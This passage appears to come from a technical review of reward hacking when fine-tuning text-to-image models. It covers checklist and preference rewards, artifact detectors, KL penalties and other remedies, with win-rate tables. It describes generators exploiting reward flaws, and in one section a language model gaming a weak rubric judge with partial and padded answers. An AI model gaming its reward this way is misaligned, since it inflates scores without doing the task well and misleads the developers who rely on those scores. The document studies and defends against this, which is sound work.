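Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the model trained with the preference reward and both checklists. Two faults recurred. The model added garbled text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin when the prompt hadn't asked for any writing. It also drifted toward photorealism when the prompt specified another style. When prompted for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, the base model kept the storybook look, but the trained model produced something closer to a photograph.

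The text detector prompts Qwen3.6-27B with a yes/no question about the finished image. Because photorealism is a matter of degree, the photorealism detector uses a judge to compare the new image with the base model's image for the same prompt and pick the one that looks more like a photograph. It runs this comparison in both orders, and only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography. Without a check on whether each detector suited the prompt, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9%.

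A detected fault changes only the preference score:

z′ = z − v·max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalized preference score, and v is 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The formula cancels a positive preference score and leaves a negative one alone. Suppose the generator makes three images for a prompt that isn't strict:

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Fault detected? | Total before veto | Total after veto |
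|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.4 | Yes | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Before the veto, the average for the prompt is 1.03, so training favors image A, and image B is just below the average. After the veto, the average drops to 0.43, and only image B is above it.

Image B has no fault, so the veto leaves its preference score unchanged. If passing the detector added a bonus, a generator could raise its score by never drawing any writing, even on a shop sign that should have some.

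Ban and colleagues also trained a model with the detectors' verdicts added to the total reward as another score instead of used as a veto. That model won 52.6% of comparisons with the base model, while the model trained with the veto won 63.5%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were 47.3% and 56.7%. The gap was wider when PickScore replaced the Arena preference reward, with win rates of 41.9% and 57.1% when Gemini was the judge.

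The veto doesn't change the checklist scores, so a fault that also makes a requested object easier to recognize can still raise the reward. An unattractive image with garbled text, like image C, gets no penalty for the text.

### What each part contributed

The table gives each FLUX.2 model's win rate against the base model, in percent, on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
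|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, with constraints and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Adding faithfulness to the preference reward led to a large improvement under both judges, Gemini and GPT-5.4. The constraints added 5.3 points under Gemini but only 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore as the preference reward, they added 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. The constraints probably help, since no comparison showed a loss, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

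The vetoes made no clear difference to the win rate. They may still have changed the images, because clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model with vetoes and 3% for the model without them. Counting garbled strings and unwanted photorealism before and after would better test whether the detectors worked.

The best model came from averaging. Ban and colleagues had left FLUX.2's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter. They took the changes that two adapters made, one trained with vetoes and one without, and averaged them:

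Δ = ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Averaging the two models needs no further training. The models had mostly failed on different prompts, so the average could recover some of each one's losses. The average won 56.0% of comparisons on prompts that only the model without vetoes had clearly lost, and 39.7% on those that only the veto model had lost.

Averaging two saved versions from the same veto run reached only 64.4%, so combining different runs seems to matter. But this comparison doesn't show that the runs need different rewards. Two models trained on the same reward with different random seeds might have complemented each other just as well, but Ban and colleagues trained with only one seed.

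Live votes on Arena confirm the overall improvement. The base model had a rating of 1,133, the model with gated constraints 1,190 and the averaged model 1,202. So 57 points of the 69-point gain came before the detectors and the averaging were added. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the votes can't establish that the final 12-point gain is real.

### Applying the recipe to other models

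Ban and colleagues tried the recipe on only one other base model, Ideogram 4. Post-training badly damaged its lettering, so they added a fourth score. A vision-language model transcribes all the writing in the image without seeing the prompt, and each requested phrase earns

0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

The partial credit lets the generator learn before it can spell a whole phrase correctly. With this score included, the preference and faithfulness rewards produced a model that won 40.1% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.9% according to GPT-5.4. Gated constraints raised these win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%. The researchers found no clear exploits among the failures this time, so they wrote no detectors. A detector that one model needs may be unnecessary for another, so each new model needs its own review of failures.

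The recipe also works on a smaller scale. With 1,000 training prompts and the public PickScore in place of the Arena reward, the averaged FLUX.2 model won 61.5% of comparisons. The same method with all 10,000 prompts reached 62.6%.

No one checked the faithfulness questions by hand, so a badly written question could distort the generator's reward every time its prompt came up. The scores are also not fully independent, because Qwen3.6-27B answers both checklists and runs both detectors, and the preference reward is built on the same model. A flaw that Qwen consistently fails to detect could affect none of the scores.

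### A reward for malformed pictures

The Arena detectors check for garbled text and the wrong style, but not for extra fingers or a warped tennis racket. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to penalize such defects, after finding that existing rewards often failed to. They needed only about 200 labeled images because they improved the question they asked a vision-language model, without changing the model.

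They began by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program collected the images it got wrong, had a language model consider the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the wordings that worked best. One finished version names irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of a "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

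p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

They then added this score to their earlier rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. The table shows GPT-4o's grades for the 7-billion-parameter version, without and with ArtifactReward. The untrained model scored 0.547 for realism and 0.553 for aesthetics. T2I-R1 is an existing recipe that combines HPS, an object detector, ORM and a question-answering model.

| Other rewards | Realism | Aesthetics |
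|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism improved in every row, including the one that already combined four rewards. The aesthetic grade fell noticeably only where the mixture included HPS, and it stayed above the untrained model's. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color, which many users would consider an improvement.

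ArtifactReward only partly repaired the damage from HPS. The grade for matching the prompt rose from 0.416 to 0.426, still slightly below the untrained model's 0.434. The study also has no human comparison of the trained generators. GPT-4o graded realism, and the training reward came from another model's answer to a similar question, so GPT-4o and that model may share some errors.

Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem with Krea 2. When they optimized only for aesthetics and prompt following, the generator learned to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General vision-language judges often missed these faults, so the team trained a dedicated artifact reward. Its final mixture has four parts, and *WeLM-Image* describes another mixture of four. Both resemble the Arena recipe, but they differ in which faults they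 target:

| What the reward covers | Arena recipe | Krea 2 | WeLM-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appeal | Reward learned from votes | Reward learned from comparisons | Model trained to compare two images |
| Requested content | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| Writing | Veto on garbled text | Text-rendering reward | Text-rendering reward |
| Visible faults | Veto on unwanted photorealism | Artifact reward | Reward for natural textures and lighting |
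| Additions | Constraint checklist for strict prompts | None | Penalty for writing that doesn't belong |

The general aesthetic reward is the main driver of Krea 2's training. Lee and colleagues considered having a vision-language model compare pairs of images, which can make better use of the model's reasoning. They chose a reward that scores each image separately because it needs much less compute at scale. They also dropped or gave less weight to prompts that were too easy or too hard, much as they did when training the prompt expander. They don't report results with and without each reward, so their experience supports the need for an artifact score but doesn't measure its effect.

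### Learning readable rules from votes

A checklist for each prompt leaves open how to judge general appeal, and a preference reward hides its reasons in a single number. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, try to turn votes into written rules that apply to every prompt. They use only 256 pairs of images. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why the winner might have won, and turns the explanation into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then estimates the probability p that an image follows each rule, and the reward is

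r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Np_N

A program finds the weights by fitting this r to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero, and the program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. Gemini then examines pairs that the rules still rank wrongly and proposes more rules. The whole process takes two to four hours on four graphics processors.

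RubricRL, an earlier method by Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), also replaced a single opaque score with written criteria. According to Kao and colleagues, it writes new criteria for each prompt and weights them equally, so it mainly covers what the prompt states.

Kao and colleagues used their rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared the result with that of training on HPSv3 itself. The table gives scores on short and long prompts from TIIF and UniGenBench++, two tests of how well images follow instructions.

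| Training reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's votes | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

The rules did better in every column even though they came from a tiny part of the same vote collection. One possible reason is that the method doesn't change the judge's weights. Su and colleagues found that training a vision-language model on votes eroded its ability to check positions and arrangements. HPSv3 is still much better at predicting the kind of votes it was trained on, with 74.0% accuracy on its test set compared with 63.9% for the rules.

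Thirty graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the rule-trained model 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of about four points was calculated as if all 600 choices were independent, but the choices cover only 20 prompts, so the uncertainty about other prompts is larger.

The published rules also show which qualities the judge learned to reward from the votes. In one set learned from HPSv3's votes, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, favors realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, ranks composition and atmosphere above accurate text or object counts when the picture looks much better. Rules about including the requested objects or subjects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02. Similar rules split the weight between them, so a small weight doesn't prove that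 voters ignored missing objects. But if a prompt asks for six turtles, a reward that includes the composition rule could easily score a beautiful picture of eight above a dull picture of six.

HPSv3 may have the same bias, but no one can find it by reading the network's weights. A developer can read these rules, delete the biased one and refit the others in seconds. But the rules require more computation, because the judge has to assess every image once for each rule, or about 800,000 times for 40,000 images.

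### How a generator can game a checklist

One prompt in the Arena experiments was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The model trained on preference and faithfulness, without constraints, also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues think the checklist may encourage such additions, because an extra object can make a requested idea easier to recognize.

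A short hypothetical checklist illustrates how the horse could increase the reward. Suppose the steam shapes are so faint that the judge doesn't recognize them as toys.

| Question | Depends on | Faint steam shapes | The same, plus a wooden horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cup of tea? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is steam rising from it? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Are there toys? | – | No | Yes |
| 4. Are the toys made of steam? | 2, 3 | No | No |
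| Score | | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The horse contradicts the prompt but raises the score. Adding a question about solid toys to the checklist could make it lower the score instead, and Ban and colleagues report that extra constraints removed some additions of this kind.

A generator can also exploit the constraint score by drawing very little, as with the flat white background, because this is the easiest way to avoid unrequested objects. Combining the scores helps because exploiting one can lower another. Extra objects lose points on constraints, an empty scene probably loses points on preference, and a beautiful picture of the wrong thing loses points on faithfulness. A generator can still raise its reward through any flaw that none of the scores penalize. For instance, a picture that drifted from Beskow's style to a glossy cartoon might not trigger the photorealism detector, which only compares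 how much the images look like photographs.

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from language models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a checklist as the reward. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the checklist items that the model had newly passed and asked three stronger judges from different developers to check them:

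exploitation rate = newly passed items that all three judges reject / all newly passed items

With a weak judge in training, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge typically accepted answers that met only part of a requirement or only matched its general topic, or it assumed something the answer never stated. A similar mistake in image generation would be accepting a picture of a wooden horse when the prompt asked for a toy made of steam.

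The stronger judge didn't solve the other half of the problem. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while those who didn't use it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every item in these checklists rewarded the presence of something, and none subtracted points for errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues studied only text, but a faithfulness checklist for images has the same structure, and the toy horse is an example of padding in an image.

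Their measure would also work for image generators. A developer could collect the checklist items that an image model has just begun to pass, have several unrelated judges recheck them, and ask people which images they prefer without showing them the checklist. If the other judges reject many of the new passes, the training judge needs replacing. If they accept the passes but people still prefer the base model's images, the checklist is missing a question, and the developer can look for it in the images that lost.

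## Limiting how far training departs from the original model

Repairing a reward takes time, and the repaired version will still have gaps. Developers can also keep the reward as it is and limit how training uses it. They can stop the run early, penalize distance from the base model, discount scores that look unreliable, or change what each image is compared with. They can combine any of these methods with a better reward, but most of them slow training or reduce the improvement it produces.

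### Stopping early

In the run on an aesthetic predictor described earlier, Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training early, at the seventh epoch. They gave two reasons: the predictor did not take the prompt into account, and it had learned from a fairly small set of about 176,000 ratings.

Stopping early requires no extra computation, but the best stopping point varies between setups. In the same paper's comparison of methods, ReFL's images were already overoptimized after 14 updates, while DDPO's had barely improved on the base model early in training. The same stopping point also applies to every prompt, so some images will already be worse when others could still have improved.

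The measure used to choose the stopping point also matters. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) used the training reward to compare each saved version's images with the base model's, and kept the earliest version at which the most images scored higher. If the reward is faulty, this rule can select a version that has already learned to exploit it, so a held-out measure is safer.

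### The KL penalty in practice

A KL penalty acts throughout the run. At each denoising step, the trained network and the base network each predict an average for the next picture, and the program adds the same amount of noise to either one. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence has a simple form:

KL = |m_trained − m_base|² / (2s²)

Here the m's are the two predicted averages and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The penalty is therefore a squared difference between the two networks' predictions. The program multiplies it by a strength β and subtracts it from the training objective. Every update takes some extra computation because the program must also compute the base network's predictions.

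Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty on three rewards. Each cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it. The base model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Training reward | Base model's task score | Task score after training | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 2.77 / 4.01 | 0.44 / 1.03 |
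| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 3.66 / 4.06 | 0.58 / 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 / 23.31 | 4.16 / 4.22 | 1.24 / 1.28 |

The penalty preserved image quality for the two rule-based rewards with almost no loss in task performance. For PickScore, its main benefit was variety, since the generator trained without it converged on a single style. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't just a form of early stopping, because the penalized run reached the same reward with better images, though it took longer. Reward hacking still occurred on some prompts. The quality figures come from automatic scorers, while the evidence for the loss of variety is a set of example images.

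The penalty's drawback is more obvious when training time is fixed. *GARDO* repeated the GenEval experiment with a limit of 2,000 steps. The score reached 0.95 without a penalty but only 0.81 with β = 0.01. The same paper tested the penalty with DiffusionNFT, where the GenEval score after 400 steps was 0.94 without it and 0.72 with it. Training the penalized model for 1,200 steps raised its score to 0.90, but its PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96, below the base model's 22.40. In that run, the penalty had seemed protective partly because the model hadn't yet learned much.

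### Choosing the strength

Liu and colleagues adjusted β until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. They ended up with 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tried five values between 0 and 1 in one of their experiments and kept the one that gave the most improvement.

These numbers don't transfer well to other setups. In the exponential formula given earlier, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Flow-GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the reward's units, but it can also magnify tiny score differences while the penalty stays the same. *GARDO* found that leaving out the division helped slightly. In a text-rendering run without a penalty, this change raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and lowered the trained reward only from 0.93 to 0.92. The base model's HPSv3 score was 9.70, so the change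 closed only a small part of the gap.

A practical way to choose β is to make short training runs at several values and plot a held-out score against the trained reward. The developer should compare the runs at equal reward, because at equal numbers of steps a strong penalty will look safe only because the model has changed little. The values should also be fairly close together, since exploits can become dominant within a narrow range of β.

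### Faults the base model already has

Keeping a generator close to its base model can't correct failures the base model already has. If the base model draws a real dragon when the prompt only mentions one in a simile, or makes nearly every doctor a man, a generator that stays close to it will do the same. Any correction has to come from the reward, and the penalty for departing from the base model works against it.

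*GARDO* uses the exponential formula to show that if two images have the same reward, training with a KL penalty keeps their relative frequency the same as in the base model. If the base model makes a good picture a hundred times less often than a bad one with the same reward, the good picture will still be a hundred times rarer after training.

A counting experiment in the same paper shows how much the penalty can matter. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten, which the base model got right 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 9% with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. The stronger penalty also lowered accuracy on the counts used in training, to 41% compared with 77% without a penalty.

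### Penalizing only doubtful images

*GARDO* tries to avoid this cost by applying the penalty only where the reward looks wrong. For each image, the program calculates how often it beats the other images in the batch, first on the training reward and then on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor:

doubt = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other scorers

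If a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but an average of only 20% on the other two scorers, its doubt is the difference, 0.7, and the picture is probably legible but ugly. The KL penalty applies only to the 10% or so of images with the most doubt.

The method also replaces the reference model with the current generator after 100 updates, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. The table shows some results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. PickScore and HPSv3 are the fairest checks here, because neither was used in training.

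| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same reward as unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage. It also got ten objects right 38% of the time, better than any setting of the ordinary penalty. But it scored slightly lower than the base model on PickScore and HPSv3, while the ordinary penalty kept both scores above the base model's. The study includes no human ratings.

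Resetting the reference risks letting the generator drift away from the original model. The earlier calculation showed that penalizing distance only from the previous round's generator lets an exploit take over within a few rounds. GARDO's longer text-rendering run shows a mild version of this drift. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, the reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. Developers who use resets should keep comparing their images with the original model's.

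### Confidence from contrasting prompts

Another way to detect an unreliable score is to ask whether the reward can tell the prompt from similar ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues call their version TextNorm. For the prompt "a photo of two dogs", a language model or a simple rule supplies alternatives such as "three dogs" and "three cats". The reward model scores the same image under each of them, and the new score is

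exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ)]

where r₀ is the score under the real prompt, r₁ to r_m are the scores under the alternatives, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them.

Suppose an attractive picture of three dogs scores 1.2 for "two dogs", 1.3 for "three dogs" and −0.4 for "three cats". A plainer picture that shows two dogs scores 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The first picture gets the higher original reward for "two dogs". With τ = 0.5, its new score is 0.44 and the second picture's is 0.80, so the second ranks higher.

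The full method combines the normalized scores of ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts subtracts a penalty when the two disagree. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested it on 27,500 images that people had labeled as matching or not matching their prompts. They measured how often a scorer ranks a matching image above a mismatched one, where guessing would give 0.5. On counting prompts, PickScore achieved 0.731 and TextNorm 0.807. Over all prompts, normalizing with contrasting prompts alone raised PickScore's result from 0.764 to 0.780. Adding the second reward model accounted for much of the gain, raising the result to 0.822. The contrasting prompts also have to be relevant, because randomly chosen ones lowered the result to 0.641.

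People then compared images that trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from 30 prompts. With supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on matching the text as the ordinary rewards, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, TextNorm's advantage on matching the text was larger, but its images looked worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect this is because their annotators had mainly judged whether images matched the text.

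The formula also suggests that TextNorm needs a separate measure of quality. If an image's beauty adds the same amount to its score under every prompt, that amount cancels out, so the new score doesn't reward beauty. TextNorm also multiplies the scoring work, since the reward model has to score each image once for every alternative prompt.

### Flattened gradients

When backpropagation raises a score through fine, meaningless patterns, the gain is often fragile, so a tiny further change to the image would remove it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* uses this to filter them out. Its method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of an image with approximately the lowest score within a small distance ρ of it:

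r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ·g/|g|)

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels. The program changes the image slightly in the direction that hurts the score most, then trains on the result. It makes a similar change to the generator's weights. CLIPDraw's cropped and tilted copies served much the same purpose.

To test whether fragile scores go with worse pictures, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness, meaning how far the score fell under the small change, throughout the run. As sharpness increased, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This doesn't prove that sharpness caused the decline, because many things change together over one training run.

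The comparisons with and without flattening are better evidence. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp alone lowered PickScore from the base model's 20.55 to 20.21, and adding flattening raised it to 21.53. Flattening improved ReFL's PickScore only from 21.96 to 22.13. AlignProp's larger gain is probably partly due to how poorly it had trained without flattening.

Seventeen people also compared images from the newer Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened versions 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% of the time for matching the text. The paper calls this study too small to be conclusive.

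RSA-FT requires a differentiable reward and has to generate the image again with the altered weights, which roughly doubles the work of each update. It also can't remove a broad bias in the reward, such as higher scores for saturated color, because a saturated picture will still score well after a tiny change to its pixels.

### Ceilings for individual prompts

Some prompts allow much higher scores than others. A reward that favors detail may give 0.9 to a good picture of a cathedral but never more than 0.6 to a good minimalist logo. If training keeps pushing the logo's score up, the model may only be able to raise it by adding things that don't belong. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* attributes this problem to methods that use the same target for all prompts, and sets a separate target for each prompt instead.

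Before training, the program makes 50 images for each prompt and scores them with several rewards. It discards an image if another scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. If three images score (0.8, 0.3), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5) on two rewards, it keeps the first two and discards the third, because the second scores higher on both. The remaining images form the Pareto frontier.

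During training, a technique called optimal transport matches weaker images to points on the frontier in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between their scores. The loss shrinks as an image approaches its target, so training pushes less hard to raise a score that is already close to the best the prompt allows.

The recipe also uses GPT-4o to inspect images at regular intervals for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier saved version of the model. Training then continues with the remaining rewards and updates the frontier from new images. The precomputation took two hours, about 12% of training time, and each update became 3% slower.

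The researchers started with four rewards and ended with two, ICT and HP, which come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues. The share of images that beat the base model's on both rewards was 48.0%, compared with 36.2% after training on HP alone. Using only the precomputed ceilings gave 34.1%, so the ceilings alone didn't beat a well-chosen single reward.

Ten annotators preferred the method's images to the base model's 76.3% of the time, and to those of the model trained on HP alone 61.3% of the time. The study had 300 prompts, but every published win rate is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests about 93 judgments per comparison. If so, the margin of error is about ten points, and the advantage over HP alone is only just distinguishable from chance.

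### Rewarding a difference

Many rewards favor a particular look whatever the prompt. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 favors reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Their method, called SRPO, scores each image twice, adding a desirable phrase to the prompt the first time and an undesirable one the second. The reward is the difference:

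r = score(image, "realistic" version of the prompt) − score(image, "computer-generated" version)

If a reddish tint raises both scores by 0.5, the difference between them stays the same. TextNorm relies on the same cancellation, but its prompts differ in content, while the prompts here differ in a quality that the developer wants to change.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with this reward and with several existing methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five ratings each. The last column gives the share of images rated excellent overall.

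| Method | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| SRPO's training method, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 0.668 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

Every method that raised the HPSv2.1 score lowered the share of excellent images. SRPO, which took only ten minutes to train on 32 processors, left the score unchanged and increased that share more than fivefold. The fifth row shows the same training method with the ordinary reward, which suggests the improvement came from changing the reward. The SRPO result is the strongest evidence from human evaluation for any method in this section.

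The developer still has to choose the phrases, and that choice applies to every prompt. Rewarding realism suits a generator whose pictures look artificial, but it could also make a requested storybook illustration look more like a photograph, which is the fault that Ban and colleagues built a detector for. The difference doesn't reward getting the objects right, which is consistent with the small drop in GenEval.

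### Comparing images with references

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the reward change during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses eight reference pictures for each prompt, made by the stronger generator Qwen-Image. When pictures from the generator being trained begin to outscore the references on PickScore, the program treats this as a sign of hacking. It then adjusts part of PickScore so that the references score higher and the new pictures lower, and training continues with the adjusted reward.

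This doesn't work for a rule such as text accuracy, which has no weights to adjust, so the method adds a second score for similarity to a reference picture. Another version drops the existing rewards and trains a small classifier to tell reference pictures from generated ones, using features from DINOv2, a general image-encoding network.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 3, people preferred the aesthetics of Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's 85.3% of the time when the reward was text accuracy. With PickScore as the reward, they preferred Adv-GRPO's images 70.0% of the time, a result the paper attributes to aesthetics in its introduction and image quality in its abstract. They preferred the aesthetics of the version with the DINOv2 classifier to those of the base model 72.4% of the time.

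The reference pictures become the new proxy. Mao and colleagues use references in one style to teach the generator that style, but training this way could also teach it the references' mistakes. In the study by Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, Qwen-Image drew the comparison object in similes more often than any other model, and a generator trained to resemble its pictures might make the same mistake.

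### Keeping images varied

A score for one image can't reveal that the generator makes the same picture every time. To detect that, the reward has to depend on a whole set of images. GARDO does this within the group of 24 made from each prompt. DINOv3 encodes every image, and the program measures the distance d from each one to its nearest neighbor. It then changes the advantages:

new advantage = A × d if A is above zero, and A otherwise

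A good image gets more credit if it is unusual than if the group contains a near-duplicate. Bad images get no extra credit for being unusual, so training does not encourage strange failures.

On GenEval, this step raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84. The score is not independent of the training, because both use DINOv3. The result also depends on the training method. With DiffusionNFT, the full GARDO recipe reached only 14.57, better than the 11.78 without it but far below the base model.

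Variety can also be restored after training. Jena and colleagues, who proved that unrestrained optimization ends in a single image per prompt, propose a method called annealed importance guidance. It runs the base model and the trained model together while making a picture and blends their predictions:

prediction = (1 − w)·base + w·trained

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 over the denoising steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained weights for different parts of the process and found that early steps mainly determine the content and later steps the fine detail. The blend should therefore keep much of the base model's variety in layout and subject while taking its fine detail from the trained model.

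Jena and colleagues report that people found the guided images more varied and of better quality. The method needs no retraining, but running two networks slows generation. It is also a poor choice when training was meant to correct the content of the images. If the trained model has learned to draw six turtles and the base model draws eight, letting the base model control the early steps could bring back the extra two.

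### Choosing a remedy

The table lists common symptoms with their likely causes and a first thing to try. The actual cause may be different, so the developer should look at the images before changing the training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scores rise, then fall | Training continued too long | Keep the best earlier version | Any later improvement |
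| The task score is high but images are noisy or blurred | The reward measures only the task | KL penalty | Slower training, and the base model's faults remain |
| A run with a KL penalty barely improves | The penalty is too strong | Lower β, or penalize only doubtful images | Less protection, or extra scorers to run |
| Attractive images show the wrong content | Beauty outweighs fidelity in the score | Contrasting prompts | More scoring, and possibly plainer images |
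| Fine patterns appear during backpropagation | The reward is sensitive to tiny changes | Flattened gradients | About twice the work per update |
| Some prompts get worse while others improve | Prompts have different attainable scores | A ceiling for each prompt | 50 images per prompt before training |
| Every image has the same tint or gloss | The reward favors a look whatever the prompt | Reward the difference between two phrasings | The chosen quality affects every prompt |
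| Different starting noise gives nearly the same image | The reward ignores variety | Diversity-weighted advantages, or blending with the base model | An image encoder in training, or slower generation |
| The base model has the same fault | The fault came before this training | A reward that targets the fault, better data or a stronger base model | New data or another training run |
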